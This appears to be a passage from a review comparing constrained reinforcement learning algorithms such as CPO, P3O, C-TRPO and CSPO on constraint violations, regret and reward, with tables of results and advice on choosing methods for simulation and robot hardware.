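*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests algorithms on problems from operations research. In one task with limits on inventory and equipment use, CPO and TRPO with a plain multiplier were among the fastest to reduce violations, while P3O reduced them more gradually. Results varied widely among algorithms that learn from stored episodes. DDPG with a multiplier had the most violations of any algorithm at the end, while two versions of SAC complied about as fast as CPO.

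Two further papers test their own methods. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a variant of P3O that had the lowest violations in two of three groups of tasks, with slightly less reward. *CAPSULE* (2026) first trains a model of the robot's dynamics on existing data. In a hopping task, this method had the fewest violations, and TRPO with a plain multiplier had the most.

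| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| PID violates less than a plain multiplier | Milosevic and colleagues (all eight tasks); OmniSafe | Zhang and colleagues (higher violation rate in some tasks) |
| P3O violates less than a plain multiplier | Milosevic and colleagues (all eight tasks, with PPO); OmniSafe | Tomilin and colleagues (seven of eight tasks) |
| PCPO violates less than CPO | Milosevic and colleagues (all four speed tasks); OmniSafe | Milosevic and colleagues (three of four navigation tasks) |
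| CUP mostly keeps to the limit | OmniSafe | Milosevic and colleagues (highest average regret in both groups) |
| TRPO with a plain multiplier violates a lot | Milosevic and colleagues; *CAPSULE* | *SafeOR-Gym* (among the quickest to comply) |

### Why the rankings disagree

Settings are probably the largest cause. *CSPO* retested many of the algorithms in the C-TRPO benchmark on some of the same tasks. The table gives final reward, then final cost.

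| Method | Goals, Milosevic and colleagues | Goals, *CSPO* | Hopper, Milosevic and colleagues | Hopper, *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 20.9 / 29.6 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 1,669 / 20.4 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
| CPO | 20.4 / 28.2 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| PPO with PID | 6.1 / 21.8 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 1,658 / 18.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| PPO, plain multiplier | 9.4 / 22.5 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 240 / 38.8 | 607 / 22.6 |
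| IPO | 6.6 / 25.6 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 1,535 / 24.9 | 186 / 27.1 |

The first three methods earned similar rewards in both papers, but the plain multiplier and IPO did not. IPO did far better in one task and far worse in the other. A difference in overall caution would have shifted the results for both tasks in the same direction, so something else must also have changed, such as the scaling of rewards and costs.

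P3O's penalty weight may have been too small in CRAX. P3O learned faster than both multiplier methods in five of the eight tasks, as an agent with too weak a penalty would. Neither paper tests this explanation.

The cost limit can also change the ranking of methods. *SB-TRPO* trained ten existing algorithms with a limit of zero, and C-TRPO's final reward in the hopping task was 4.2, compared with about 1,600 in the two papers above. C-TRPO's trust region depends on how far the cost is below the limit. Cost can't fall below a limit of zero, so C-TRPO may have spent nearly all of training on recovery steps. CPO, which can still improve reward when cost is exactly zero, reached 880. The limit may not be the whole explanation, because raising it to 15 generally did little to improve the algorithms' rewards in the easier tasks.

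Starting policies differ between tasks, which affects regret more than final cost. Robots navigating among hazards often start above the cost limit, which probably explains why every method in the C-TRPO benchmark had a regret of at least 800 in every navigation task. Studies also treat early training differently. Sikchi and colleagues gave every safety method a safe starting policy, and *CSPO* counts violations only after the first 30% of training.

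With five seeds or fewer, many of the smaller differences are unreliable. For example, CUP's regret in the button task was 23,726, with an interval from about 12,900 to 44,200.

Most of these papers introduce one of the methods they test, and that method usually does well. Milosevic and colleagues are a partial exception. They introduced C-TRPO but found that P3O had lower regret, which makes that finding more believable. OmniSafe is less independent than it looks because several of its developers also worked on CUP. CRAX and SafeOR-Gym were built as benchmarks, so their developers had less reason to favour one algorithm.

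### What fewer violations cost in reward

In the C-TRPO benchmark's speed tasks, most of the safer methods gave up little reward. P3O, C-TRPO and PPO with PID each earned at least 95% of the best reward, while PCPO earned only 62%.

The results were different in navigation. Compared with CPO, P3O halved regret in the goal task but earned nearly three quarters less reward. PID earned about 70% less reward and reduced regret by only 12%. C-TRPO lost no reward, but it reduced regret by just 3%. The results probably differ between the two groups of tasks because a robot can run just under the speed limit and still cover a lot of ground, whereas one that keeps well away from hazards often can't reach its goal.

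### Choosing a method

When training stays in simulation, final reward and cost matter most, so high regret is no reason to reject a method. TRPO with a plain multiplier is a reasonable first choice because it usually finished within the limit, although it did badly in the hopping task. In its own paper, CSPO always finished within the limit and had the highest reward of any compliant method in the four navigation tasks, but these comparisons include no independent test of it.

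C-TRPO and LBPO are more attractive when a safe starting policy is known. Both slow down as they approach the cost limit, and LBPO produced few unsafe policies when it started from a safe one. C-TRPO has better evidence on reward, but it's a poor choice when the limit is zero. None of these studies compares C-TRPO with LBPO.

It is harder to recommend a method for real hardware, because every result in these comparisons comes from simulation and no method avoided violations in every task. It makes sense to train as much as possible in a simulator, then continue on the robot with a safety layer or a backup controller that can override the policy. If records from an earlier system exist, CAPSULE's approach of learning the dynamics from them first is promising. It reduced violations in every environment tested but did not eliminate them.

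The rankings are little help when costs are very rare, because the standard tasks produce costs in many episodes. *CSPO* acknowledges that sparse costs can make its gradient estimates noisy. *SB-TRPO* attributes part of the danger that remains in all the methods it tested to sparse costs and sampling noise, and recommends adding safeguards at deployment. A designer who already knows what the rare hazard is should add an override for it, since any of these algorithms would have to encounter the hazard before learning to avoid it.
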